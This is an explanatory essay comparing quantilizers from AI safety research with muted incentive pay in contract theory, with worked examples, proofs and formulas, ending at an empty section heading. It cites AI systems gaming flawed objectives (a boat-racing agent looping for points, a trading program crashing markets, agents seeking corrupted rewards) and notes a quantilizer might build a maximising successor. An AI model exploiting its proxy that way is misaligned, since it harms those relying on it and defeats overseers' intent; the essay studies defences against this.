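# Quantilizers and muted incentives as responses to an imperfect objective

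## What problem do quantilizers and muted incentives answer?

Quantilizers and muted incentives address the same problem. A person or organisation wants something done, can measure only part of what it wants, and must decide how strongly the measure should influence whoever does the work. A quantilizer is a decision rule for AI systems. It picks at random among the higher-scoring actions in a range that its designers already trust, whereas an ordinary optimiser takes the action with the highest score. Muted incentives come from contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how agreements shape behaviour. Under muted incentives, pay depends only weakly on measured results, or not at all.

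The economists' standard example is a schoolteacher. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a debate of the time over whether schools should pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder and take more interest in how their students did. Opponents expected them to drill the narrow skills that standardised exams cover and neglect what the exams miss, such as encouraging curiosity or helping students speak and write well. The opponents preferred a fixed wage, and Holmström and Milgrom's model gives conditions under which they are right. The paper also mentions a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who cheated in 1989 by giving her geography classes the answers to statewide test questions to improve her own performance rating.

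In November 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI, announced a paper on quantilizers by Jessica Taylor, one of its research fellows. Taylor's abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New paper*, describes an AI trading program tasked with making money on the stock market without taking into account whether it causes a crash. Because the objective counts only money, a strategy that crashes the market ranks above one that doesn't but earns slightly less. MIRI also gives a medical example, in which a system with the goal of reducing cancer rates could score well by raising the rate of some other fatal illness.

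An incomplete measure, such as a test that ignores curiosity, can still be useful, and it does little damage until rewards give people a reason to exploit its flaws. In *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, a survey of the economics of incentives, Gibbons (2001) uses small algebraic examples to show two ways this happens. In the first, a job consists of two valuable activities, and the measure registers only one. Pay based on the measure gives the agent no reason to do the other, so the agent neglects it. The teacher who gives up on essay-writing is an example of this neglect. In the second, the measure registers both activities, but only one has any value. Pay then draws effort into the worthless activity, which is a form of gaming, as with the teacher who hands out answers.

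Gaming can be very expensive. Holmström's Nobel prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how the American bank Wells Fargo measured its branch managers' performance daily and kept tightening their sales goals. Some managers opened accounts for customers without telling them. Those accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million but led to $185 million in penalties, and Holmström thinks the harm to the bank's reputation was far larger. In Atlanta, where school staff were also under pressure over test results, an investigation found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools.

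Software does the same without any intent to cheat. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several instances, including a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It scored best by driving in a small circle and hitting a single boost repeatedly, and it never completed the race.

People tell these stories because the incentives went wrong, so we can't use them to decide how strong incentives should be in general. Gibbons also cites a success, a firm of car-windshield installers where output rose after the firm moved from salaries to piece rates. He points out that few jobs are so narrow and so easy to monitor. An argument for weaker incentives has to be based on what the measure leaves out.

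### Terms and notation

The teacher and the trading program share most of their parts, and the same terms can describe both. A dash marks a part that one of the two remedies does not use.

| Term | Meaning | Teacher | Trading program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | whoever wants something done | the school authority | the program's operators |
| Agent | the person or system that chooses the actions | the teacher | the program |
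| Proxy, U | the measured objective that determines the agent's score or pay, and that leaves out part of what the principal values | test scores | money earned |
| Unmeasured harm, c | the loss an action causes that the proxy does not register | lost curiosity, weaker writing | a market crash |
| Incentive slope, b | how much the agent's reward rises per unit of the proxy | bonus per point of test score | – |
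| Base distribution, γ | a trusted probability distribution over actions | – | the trades careful people would make, weighted by how likely they are to make them |
| Fraction, q | the top share of the base distribution, ranked by the proxy, from which a quantilizer samples | – | 0.1 for the top tenth |
| Default behaviour | what the agent does when the proxy carries no weight | teaching for a fixed wage | sampling from the whole of γ |

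The true value of an action *a* is its score minus its unmeasured harm, U(*a*) − c(*a*). Unless stated otherwise, c is never negative, so an action can turn out worse than its score but never better. The trading program fits this form directly. The teacher example needs a small adjustment because an hour taken from essay-writing is a forgone benefit, which Holmström and Milgrom treat as less effort on a second valuable task. If harm is measured as the shortfall from the most that students could have gained from untested lessons, the forgone benefit takes the same form as the crash.

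Symbols vary between the two literatures. Economists usually write c for the agent's cost of effort, whereas c in the table is the harm. Carey writes D for the base distribution and adds an "implicit reward" I to the proxy where the table subtracts the harm, so his I is −c. In the simplest contracts, the wage is w = s + bU, where s is a salary, b is the slope and U is the proxy. Setting b to zero gives a fixed wage.

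Older models of incentives assumed that nobody works without incentive pay, so default behaviour had no role in them. Holmström and Milgrom explain that this was harmless with a single task, because what the agent would have done anyway does not affect the best contract. With several tasks, default behaviour can matter a great deal. A fixed wage is a sensible way to pay teachers only if they will still do some of the teaching that tests miss. Education Next makes the same point about test preparation. Students who spend three weeks on it lose whatever they would otherwise have learned in that time, which is a lot in a school with strong professional norms and little in a school where good teaching is rare. Quantilizers depend just as heavily on their default. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of AI agents, asks where a trusted distribution would come from and leaves the question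 open.

### Insurance and distortion

Low values of b have two separate causes. The older explanation is insurance. Measured results depend partly on luck, and most employees dislike pay that varies for reasons outside their control, so an employer who imposes such variation has to pay more on average. The employer can usually bear the risk more easily. *Contract Theory* (2016), a background paper by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences for the prize that Holmström shared with Oliver Hart, concludes that pay should lean towards a fixed salary in risky industries and towards measured performance in stable ones.

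The textbook model reduces this to one line, which Gibbons derives (with k in place of his notation for the curvature of effort cost):

b = 1 / (1 + rσ²k)

In this formula, r is the agent's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance that luck adds to output, and k is the rate at which each further unit of effort becomes more costly to the agent. A steeper slope leads the agent to work harder but also exposes the agent to more risk, and the formula gives the slope that balances the two. If rσ²k equals 1, the agent keeps half of every extra unit produced. If the agent has no aversion to risk, r = 0, so b = 1 and the agent keeps all of it.

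The model does not cover teachers or trading programs, because it bases pay on output itself. Output includes everything the principal cares about apart from the wage bill, so nothing of value goes unmeasured. Gibbons admits with some embarrassment that such a model cannot even express the title of Steven Kerr's 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B".

Distortion is the other cause, and it does not depend on noise or risk aversion. Holmström's lecture gives a simple example in which the measure has no noise. The agent can raise the measure by useful work or by manipulation, and the principal values only the useful work. An incentive slope of 1 would bring out exactly the right amount of useful work, but the principal does better with a lower slope, because at 1 the agent also puts costly effort into manipulation and the principal ends up paying for it. Gibbons also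 drops risk aversion before he turns to incomplete measures. The two causes are harder to separate in the 1991 paper, because one version of its model treats an unmeasurable task as one measured with infinite noise. But Holmström and Milgrom state that risk aversion is not essential to their analysis, and their example of a home-remodelling contractor who gets a fixed price and no bonus for finishing on time also holds for a risk-neutral contractor.

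The remedies for luck and for distortion differ too. When a manager's pay depends on the company's share price, much of the luck comes from the wider economy, and the employer can remove it by comparing the price with those of similar firms. That comparison doesn't correct for value that share prices fail to capture. A measure can also closely track true value and still be unsafe to reward. Gibbons gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and its parent firm's stock price, which can rise and fall together over the business cycle even though a bonus based on earnings leads managers to ignore the long run.

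Only distortion is relevant to the comparison with quantilizers. The insurance argument does not apply to a trading program, because nobody has to compensate it for the discomfort of an uncertain income. But leaving market crashes out of its objective is the same kind of omission as having no test of curiosity. With people, flat salaries alone do not reveal which explanation applies, since a firm may be sheltering its staff from luck or may distrust its own measures. The usual test of the insurance explanation is whether firms use less incentive pay in more uncertain environments. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reports that empirical research had not confirmed this prediction. Distortion may therefore explain more of the pattern, but the finding does not prove that it does.

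### The two remedies and their origins

A quantilizer limits how far the agent's behaviour can move from a trusted distribution of actions. It picks at random from the part of that distribution that scores highest on the proxy. This limits how much more likely any single action can become than it was under the trusted distribution, however high its score.

A muted contract lets the agent choose any action but rewards it less for improving its score on a proxy measure. The agent therefore has less reason to manipulate the measure or neglect what it omits.

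*Embedded Agency* explains the quantilizer's logic with a heap of apples. If one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very probably safe, even if the picker cannot vouch for any particular apple. A picker who searches for the most extreme apple by a flawed standard loses this protection, because the standard may select the rotten one.

The economic idea came from a puzzle about firms. Existing theory predicted that performance pay would be common, but Holmström and Milgrom saw fixed wages nearly everywhere inside companies and much stronger incentives in markets. Fast-food chains showed the contrast within a single business. After royalties, a franchisee kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of revenue, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned outlet typically received no explicit incentive on sales or profit. Holmström and Milgrom explained the difference by ownership.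 The franchisee also gains or loses from the long-run value of the store, which is hard to measure. A salaried manager does not, and a large sales bonus would draw the manager's attention away from that value. The paper thus contributed as much to the theory of the firm, the study of why some work takes place inside companies and some through contracts between them, as to the theory of pay.

Holmström had encountered the problem long before, as a young corporate planner at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. He had to collect data from factories for a model that would help top management decide where to invest. The people at the factories wanted to know which numbers would get their plans funded. He came to doubt the data and advised the company to drop the project.

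Quantilizers came out of AI safety research in 2015 and 2016. Taylor presented them at a workshop of the AAAI-16 conference on artificial intelligence as a formal version of "satisficing", which means settling for an option that is good enough. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda written by MIRI staff in the same period, names two technical obstacles. Designers have to specify the right objective, and they have to build systems that avoid harm even when the objective does not quite match what they intended. Quantilizers try to address the second obstacle by taking a flawed objective as given and making it less dangerous to pursue.

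The two remedies are clearly similar, but they act at different points. An employer can change only what a teacher's decisions pay, while the designer of a program can write the decision rule itself. It is therefore an open question whether a smaller q and a larger b make the same trade, with the principal accepting more unmeasured harm for more measured gain. Another question is whether the formal guarantees match. Taylor proves a bound on expected harm relative to that of the base distribution, and the bound holds even if no one knows which actions are harmful. Holmström and Milgrom derive the best contract for a principal who already knows what each task is worth and what effort costs the agent.

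## What does a quantilizer do, and what does its theorem guarantee?

A quantilizer needs a proxy U to score actions, a base distribution γ over those actions, and a fraction q. It ranks the actions by U, using the expected score where an outcome is uncertain. It then works down the ranking from the top, adding up the actions' probabilities under γ until the total reaches q. From this top slice, it picks one action at random, in proportion to the actions' probabilities under γ. Because the slice holds only a share q of γ's probability, each action in it becomes 1/q times as likely as under γ, and actions below it get probability zero.

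Suppose the trading program has five possible actions, with these invented numbers:

| Action | Profit, U | Under γ | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on a crash, then cause one | $100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |
| Borrow heavily to buy one share | $15,000 | 4.9% | 49% | 0 |
| Bet on a takeover | $10,000 | 15% | 50% | 0 |
| Buy a few undervalued shares | $7,000 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
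| Hold an index fund | $4,000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The two highest-scoring actions make up 5% of γ, which fills half of the top tenth. The takeover bet is next. It makes up 15% of γ, but only a third of that fits in the remaining half, so the quantilizer picks it with probability 50%. If several actions tie at the boundary, Carey lets the designer put them in any order. The quantilizer's expected profit is $13,350, about double the $6,435 expected from γ, but the chance of a crash rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The maximiser earns $100,000 and is certain to cause the crash.

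At q = 1 the slice includes every action, so the program samples from γ and behaves like the careful people its designers modelled γ on. As q approaches 0, the slice shrinks to the highest-scoring action that has any probability under γ. In the table this happens once q falls to 0.001. Even then, the program never takes an action with zero probability under γ, however well it would score.

Given the score that marks the edge of the slice, the program can draw actions from γ until one reaches that score, without listing every action in advance. This takes about 1/q draws on average. Ten draws take little compute, but a million may take a lot, and a program that searches directly for high-scoring actions can easily fail to pick them in the proportions γ gives them. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, a topic page for online writing on the subject, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical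 tool than a practical design.

### The bound on expected harm

Write P(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. By construction, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ:

P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

This is the probability cap. Multiplying both sides by the harm c(a) and adding up over all actions gives the theorem:

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of sampling from γ. In MIRI's two standard cases, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most 10 times the expected harm of γ, and a 0.01-quantilizer causes at most 100 times. The proof requires c to be non-negative, because multiplying the inequality by a negative number would reverse it. It requires nothing else of c, so the bound covers even kinds of harm that nobody has thought of.

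Actual harm may be far below the bound. In the trading table, the quantilizer causes exactly ten times the expected harm of γ if only the crash is harmful, but none if only the index fund is harmful. The theorem covers just one decision, so a series of decisions needs a separate analysis.

An old objection to satisficing is that an agent that accepts any sufficiently good action might build a maximiser to do its work, since a maximiser would certainly reach the target. A quantilizer's cap limits this risk because it applies to building a maximiser as it does to any other action. If careful people would do it once in a million decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer does it at most once in 100,000. MIRI makes this argument with some caution, because it works only if such delegation is rare under γ. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, still lists the problem as open, warning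 that a quantilizer may modify itself or build a successor that maximises. Gillen suggests an added penalty for plans that gain much more power than expected.

### Why no other rule scores higher

Many rules besides quantilizers limit harm to a multiple of the harm under γ. Gillen shows that any rule that reweights γ has an effective q, equal to its average weight divided by its highest weight, and obeys the same bound as a quantilizer with that q. Suppose the actions are the numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely under γ, and each scores 100 times its value. A rule that chooses actions in proportion to their scores makes no action more than twice as likely as it is under γ, and its average score is about 67. A 0.5-quantilizer has the same limit on harm and an average score of 75.

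Taylor proved that the quantilizer does best in every comparison of this kind. The proof requires a rule's expected harm to be at most 1/q times γ's for every non-negative harm function. One such function assigns a harm of 1 to a single action, a\*, and 0 to every other action. The rule's expected harm is then P(a\*) and γ's is γ(a\*), so P(a\*) ≤ γ(a\*)/q. Since a\* could be any action, the cap applies to every action. The previous proof derived the bound on harm from the cap, so the two conditions are equivalent.

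The q-quantilizer is the rule with the highest expected score among those that obey the cap. It gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then does the same for the next, and continues until the probabilities add up to 1. Any other allocation gives probability to some action while a higher-scoring one is still below its cap, so moving probability to the higher-scoring action would raise the expected score.

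The cap also requires the rule to be random. An agent that takes one action for certain raises that action's probability by a factor of 1/γ(a), which is 1,000 for the crash in the table. When γ spreads its probability over a continuum, each action has probability zero, so taking any one for certain exceeds every finite cap. Carey points out that a common compromise fails for this reason. A program that maximises a weighted sum of its score and its similarity to human demonstrations can still settle on one action, and its losses then have no limit.

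The protection that randomness gives depends on what the agent randomises over, as well as on how much it randomises. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that can reach two states. One has a true reward just below the maximum. In the other, a fault makes the agent observe the maximum reward when the true reward is zero. One action leads to the good state and a great many lead to the faulty one. Soft-max and ε-greedy, two standard methods that randomise over actions, end up in the faulty state nearly all the time. A quantilizer that picks at random between the two states ends up there only half the time.

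### The guarantee for true value

In a January 2016 post, Taylor gave a second interpretation of the theorem, based on the proxy's accuracy. Suppose the designers don't trust U on every action but believe that it differs from true value by at most k on average over γ. This is a natural assumption if people developed the proxy by looking at ordinary behaviour. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that, with current language models, a learned reward model can likewise be accurate on typical outputs but wrong about the ones that score highest.

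Under this assumption, the most true value a rule can guarantee is its expected score minus tk, where t is the largest factor by which the rule raises any action's probability above its probability under γ. To see why, imagine an adversary who knows the rule and may put the errors anywhere, provided that their average under γ is at most k. Underestimates would only help the rule, so the adversary makes U too high. The adversary does the most damage by putting the whole error on the action whose probability rose by the factor t. An overestimate of k/γ(a) on that action averages k under γ, but it makes the rule's expected true value lower than its expected score by P(a) × k/γ(a), which equals tk.

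For any given t, the quantilizer with q = 1/t has the highest expected score, by the proof above. So some quantilizer also offers the best guarantee overall:

guaranteed true value = (expected U of the q-quantilizer) − k/q

Taylor also lets the agent do nothing, with a value of zero, if no q makes this guarantee positive.

A smaller q usually raises the expected score, but it also raises the possible loss k/q. Carey's post *When to use quantilization* (2019) works out which q is best in different cases. If U is the same for every action, moving away from γ gains nothing, so q = 1 is best. If k is zero, the agent can safely take the highest-scoring action that γ allows. If k is positive and γ covers a continuum, k/q grows without limit as q shrinks, so pure maximisation could be best only in the unusual case where the average score under γ is infinite. An intermediate q is best when fairly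 common actions score much better than the average.

A short calculation, added to Taylor's result, shows that raising q slightly to include more actions improves the guarantee as long as the next action down the ranking scores more than the current guaranteed value. At the best intermediate q, the lowest score among the included actions equals the guaranteed value.

### A worked example

This illustration, which is not from Taylor's paper, again uses actions between 0 and 1, with a uniform γ and U = 100x. Suppose each of the top 0.1% of actions causes a harm of 1,000 and the others cause none. The average harm under γ is then 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.

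A q-quantilizer samples evenly from the numbers between 1 − q and 1, so its expected score is 100 − 50q. If q is at least 0.001, that range contains all the harmful actions and the expected harm is 1/q. The expected net value is therefore 100 − 50q − 1/q.

| Rule | Expected U | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 (sampling from γ) | 50 | 1 | 49 |
| q = 0.5 | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| q ≈ 0.14 | 92.9 | 7.1 | 85.9 |
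| q = 0.1 | 95 | 10 | 85 |
| q = 0.01 | 99.5 | 100 | −0.5 |
| Maximiser | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

Net value peaks where q equals 1/√50, or about 0.14. The lowest score in the slice is then 85.9, the same as the net value, as the test for q requires. Cutting q from 1 to 0.1 adds 45 points of measured score and 9 of harm. Cutting it again to 0.01 adds only 4.5 points of score and 90 of harm. The score cannot exceed 100, but harm keeps rising in proportion to 1/q until the slice contains only harmful actions.

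These are expected values. At the best q, the program still takes a harmful action in about 7 out of 1,000 decisions and loses roughly 900 each time. An operator who could not survive one such loss would have to choose a larger q or not use the program.

The harm in this example is as bad as the theorem allows at every q in the table. If every action caused a harm of 1 instead, γ's average would be the same, but the 0.01-quantilizer would have a net value of 98.5. The designers know only k, not which case they face, so they would choose a q of about 0.14 in both.

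Designers may not have a good estimate of k either. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how to estimate the expected error and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. Gillen suggests testing the proxy on examples of ordinary behaviour that were not used to build it. Designers can then use statistical theory to calculate an upper limit on the average error from the test results. If they have no examples to spare, they can use a limit derived from theory alone, but it may be loose. Gillen mentions a limit of about 16% for a program that recognises handwritten digits, whose true error was probably about 1.8%.

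In the worked example, a limit nine times too high would lead the designers to set q to about 0.42 and get a net value of 76 instead of 86. Overestimating k by any amount can at worst leave them sampling from γ, with a net value of 49. Underestimating k is more dangerous, and it is easy to do when harms are rare. If the designers tested 500 actions drawn from γ, there would be a 61% chance that none was harmful, in which case they might conclude that the proxy was perfect and set q close to zero. Gillen's own model excludes harms of this size by assuming that all values lie between 0 and 1.

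### Is a quantilizer just a weak maximiser?

Some critics think quantilizers add nothing to the older idea of restricting how much an AI system can output. A maximiser that can output only n bits has about 2ⁿ plans to choose from. The critics argue that it performs about as well as a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ, and that anyone who considers restricted output an inadequate safeguard should think the same of quantilizers.

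If γ favours plans with short descriptions, the best plan that n bits can describe has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ or more under γ, so a quantilizer with a q of about that size selects only plans that score at least as well. Conversely, a maximiser that can output slightly more than n bits can match the quantilizer. Suppose a pseudo-random number generator draws a numbered list of plans from γ. If the list is a few times 2ⁿ plans long, it very probably includes one from the top 2⁻ⁿ of γ, and stating that plan's position takes only slightly more than n bits.

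This reasoning is sound for the proxy. Gillen likewise treats log₂(1/q) as a measure of optimisation power, the number of times an agent's choice halves the set of possibilities. A 0.1-quantilizer applies about 3.3 bits of selection and a 0.001-quantilizer about 10.

But an equal score does not imply equal harm. A maximiser with a fixed menu of 1,024 plans has only 10 bits of choice, yet if the highest-scoring plan is a catastrophe, it picks that plan every time. If careful people would choose the same plan once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 picks it at most about 0.1% of the time. A maximiser could be equally safe if its 1,024 plans were drawn at random from γ, because the catastrophe would then seldom be on the menu. The critics describe the mechanism correctly but leave out the the source of the plans, and the operators are protected only when selection is limited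 and the source is trusted. Each extra bit of selection can then at most double the expected harm.

A quantilizer can achieve little with a poor base distribution. Nearly all random motor commands leave a household robot twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer choosing among them would need an extremely small q to make a cup of coffee, and the bound on harm would be too loose to be useful. If people steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer that ranks their attempts by success makes coffee every time with only two bits of selection.

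### Should it discard the very top actions too?

It seems odd for a quantilizer to keep the most extreme actions if those are the suspicious ones. In *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, Altair (2023) asks why it doesn't sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles instead, or take the action at the 99th.

The first suggestion, sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles, weakens the guarantee because it lowers the expected score and raises the worst-case expected harm. It does better in the worked example only because the harmful actions are at the very top. There it avoids all of them and has an expected score of 94.5, whereas the 0.1-quantilizer has a net value of 85. Suppose the harmful 0.1% of actions lay around the 95th percentile instead. The narrower band holds 9% of γ's probability, so each action in it becomes 11.1 times as likely as under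 γ, compared with 10 times for the quantilizer. Expected harm is then 11.1 and net value falls to 83.4, while the quantilizer still gets 85.

Always taking the 99th-percentile action has no guarantee in this setting, because an adversary can place the whole error on that one action without changing the average under γ.

So whether to keep the highest-scoring plans depends on what the designers know about the errors. If they know only the average error, Taylor's proof applies and those plans should stay. Gillen instead assumes that the designers have a probability distribution over the true value of each plan and a limit on how badly that distribution misjudges ordinary plans. Under these assumptions the best rule is often a quantilizer, but one that excludes the highest-scoring plans where the estimates become too noisy. If the designers knew exactly how the errors and true values were distributed,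 they could calculate the best percentile and take it without randomising. According to a reply to Altair, however, this calculation can be very sensitive to small mistakes in the assumed distributions.

According to another reply, Altair's proposal works for simple tasks such as stacking blocks, where an action at the 99th percentile is good enough. It is less useful for something like curing cancer, which requires actions that people would hardly ever take.

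### The shortfall from the best action

Taylor's theorem compares a quantilizer with γ and with other rules that obey the same cap, but it doesn't limit how far the quantilizer can fall short of the truly best action. In the worked example, the best safe actions are worth almost 99.9, about 14 points more than the best quantilizer achieves on average.

A quantilizer can fall arbitrarily far short of the value available. Suppose there is also a harmless action worth a million points, with a probability of one in a billion under γ. A quantilizer with q = 0.14 would choose it about 7 times in a billion decisions, which adds less than 0.01 to its average. The bound on harm still holds and the quantilizer is still the best rule under its cap, but it misses nearly all of the available value because the cap limits the probability of rare good actions just as it does for rare bad ones.

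Everitt and colleagues do limit the shortfall, but they need stronger assumptions. They assume that the agent can visit every state and stay in any of them, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that at most a fraction p of the states show a false reward. They also assume that high rewards are reasonably common, meaning that for any threshold δ, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states show a reward of δ or more. The agent explores, picks at random one of the states that show a reward of at least δ, and stays there.

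In the worst case all the false states are above the threshold and are truly worth nothing. The chance of picking one is then at most p/(1 − δ), and every other state above the threshold is worth at least δ. The agent can therefore count on an average reward of at least

δ × (1 − p/(1 − δ))

A higher threshold makes each good state more valuable but leaves fewer of them, so the agent is more likely to pick a false one. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √p, which guarantees a reward of (1 − √p)². If 0.1% of states are false, the agent falls short of the maximum by at most about 0.06. Everitt and colleagues show that, under the same conditions, an ordinary reward-maximising agent can fall short by nearly 1, which is almost the entire available reward.

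The result depends heavily on how common good states are. With p at 0.1%, the threshold is about 0.97, and at least 3% of all states must show a reward that high. Making coffee with a joystick-controlled robot might satisfy a condition like this, since people often succeed, but finding a cure for cancer would not, because almost nothing people ordinarily do brings one closer.

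## Why does contract theory weaken pay when the measure is incomplete?

In contract theory, the employer controls only the pay and the agent chooses the actions, so deciding how steeply pay should rise with a measure requires predicting the agent's response. If steeper pay also draws effort away from unmeasured work or into gaming the measure, a one-unit gain on the measure is worth less to the employer than it seems, and pay should rise less steeply.

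### The linear model

Holmström and Milgrom model an agent who divides effort among several tasks, with t₁ the effort on the first task, t₂ the effort on the second, and so on. These efforts bring the principal a benefit B, which nobody needs to observe, and cost the agent C, which is unrelated to the unmeasured harm c. They also produce signals, such as test scores, each of which includes some normally distributed luck. The wage is linear in the signals, so with one signal U it is w = s + bU.

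The agent dislikes risk, so it values an uncertain wage at its average minus a premium of ½rσ²b², where r is the agent's risk aversion, σ² is the variance of the luck, and b is the slope of pay. Doubling the slope doubles the swings in pay, which quadruples their variance and therefore the premium.

For any slope, the agent chooses the efforts that maximise the expected wage minus the effort cost. The principal anticipates this and chooses the slope that maximises total surplus:

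B − C − ½rσ²b²

The salary s drops out because it only moves money from one party to the other. The principal can set it just high enough for the agent to accept the job, and so gains from anything that raises the total.

Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1987 that a linear wage is optimal in a model where the agent can adjust effort along the way. In a one-shot version of the problem, by contrast, the economist James Mirrlees showed that a flat wage with a drastic penalty for extremely bad results can come as close as one likes to the ideal outcome. Such results are overwhelming evidence of slacking, so a hard-working agent almost never pays the penalty. Holmström considers the example extremely unrealistic, and schemes of this kind do badly once agents can watch their results come in. Near the end of the month, a salesperson who is far short of a monthly target, or has already met it, may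 hold sales back to get a head start on the next one. Under a linear wage, one more sale always earns the same amount, so the salesperson gains nothing by delaying it.

The food company Heinz had this problem with its division managers, who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. According to Gibbons, the managers achieved steady earnings growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying for services in advance.

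### One measured task and one unmeasured task

Suppose a teacher spends effort t₁ on basic skills, which a test measures with some luck, and t₂ on higher-order thinking, which no test measures. Holmström and Milgrom find that the best slope on the test score is

b = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of one more unit of effort on each task, and σ₁² is the variance of luck in the score. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly the teacher's cost of another unit of effort on each task rises with effort on that task. C₁₂ measures how much an extra unit of effort on one task raises the cost of the next unit on the other, and is positive when the tasks compete for the teacher's time or energy.

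The numerator follows from how the teacher responds to pay. The teacher adds work on basic skills until the cost of one more unit equals b, the pay for that unit. Work on higher-order thinking earns nothing, so the teacher adds it until the cost of one more unit rises to zero. This assumes that the teacher enjoys some of that work or cares about it, because otherwise t₂ would be zero and the formula would not apply.

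If the principal raises b enough to bring out one more unit of t₁, the marginal cost of t₂ rises by C₁₂, and the teacher cuts t₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂ to bring that marginal cost back to zero. The principal gains B₁ from the extra work on basic skills but loses B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ from the reduction in other teaching. The numerator is the gain minus the loss.

The denominator is the insurance term from the single-task model, 1 + rσ²k, but k is now C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, the rate at which the marginal cost of t₁ rises when the teacher can also adjust t₂. If the teacher is risk-neutral, the denominator is 1 and the slope equals the numerator.

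The next table uses invented numbers in which B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ all equal 1.

| C₁₂ | Change in t₂ per extra unit of t₁ | Best slope, r = 0 | Best slope, rσ₁² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

In the first row, teaching basic skills makes the other teaching easier, so pay should depend more on the test than it would if basic skills were the whole job. In the second row, the tasks are independent. The test still measures only half of the teacher's work, but a risk-neutral teacher should receive the full value of that half, because tying pay less closely to the test would not lead the teacher to do more of the unmeasured half. Pay slopes fall only in the last two rows, where the tasks compete for the teacher's effort.

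If higher-order thinking were worth three times as much as basic skills, the slope in the third row would be −0.5, so pay would fall as scores rose. A teacher who could lower scores without effort would do so, and the best slope would then be zero. An employer can therefore be right to offer no incentive pay for work that is valuable and perfectly measured.

Holmström's lecture explains why some weakening of incentives is always worthwhile when tasks compete for effort. Suppose a salesperson is responsible for sales, which the firm measures perfectly, and for the firm's reputation, which it measures poorly. If the salesperson is paid the full value of each sale, the last sale is only just worth the effort it takes. The firm therefore loses almost nothing by giving up that sale, and it gains substantially if the freed effort goes into reputation, which was getting too little.

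Interactions between tasks enter the formula in this way only through the agent's own costs. For a teacher, this means whether doing more of one kind of teaching makes the other harder. Good basic skills may also make lessons in creative thinking more useful to students, but the formula has no separate term for that interaction.

### Muting with a single task

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, derives muted pay for an agent who has only one task and no aversion to risk. The agent learns something about the circumstances before deciding how hard to work. Mechanics in the car-repair shops of Sears, the American retailer, could similarly inspect a car before deciding how hard to push for a repair. Sears paid them according to the profit on the repairs that customers authorised. Gibbons recounts that mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary work,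 and that Sears abolished the scheme in 1992.

Write V_e for the true value of an extra unit of effort in a given situation and P_e for its effect on the proxy, which Baker calls P. If effort e costs the agent e²/2, the agent chooses e = b·P_e, working hardest where the proxy responds most. The average surplus is then b·E[V_e·P_e] − ½b²·E[P_e²], where E stands for the average over situations. It is highest at

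b\* = E[V_e·P_e] / E[P_e²]

The best slope b is the coefficient from a regression of V_e on P_e, with the line forced through the origin. The ideal effort in each situation is V_e, but the agent supplies b·P_e, and the surplus falls short of the ideal by half the average squared gap between them. The best b therefore minimizes the average squared error in predicting V_e from P_e, as the regression does.

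If the units make V_e and P_e each average 1, the formula becomes

b\* = (ρσ_Vσ_P + 1) / (σ_P² + 1)

where σ_V and σ_P are the standard deviations of V_e and P_e, and ρ is the correlation between them. This is a correlation between two effects of effort, so luck that moves the proxy and true value together does not raise it.

Suppose half the cars in a shop have a dangerous fault that is cheap to repair, so V_e = 1.5 and P_e = 0.5. The other half are sound, but the shop might talk their owners into expensive parts, so V_e = 0.5 and P_e = 1.5. The correlation between V_e and P_e is −1, and the best slope is 0.6. The best slope would be 0.8 with the same spreads and no correlation, and 1 if the proxy responded to effort exactly as value does. The average surplus is 0.225 at a slope of 0.6, compared with 0.125 at a slope of 1. If Sears could have dictated effort on every car, the average surplus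 would have been 0.625.

With no correlation, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + σ_P²). It resembles the insurance formula, but the variance here comes from how unevenly the proxy rewards effort rather than from luck. The agent exploits this unevenness by working where the proxy pays best.

For some incomplete measures, the optimal slope is above 1. This happens when ρσ_V is greater than σ_P, meaning that the proxy responds most to effort in the situations where effort is worth most, but understates how much more effort is worth there.

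### Distortion as an angle

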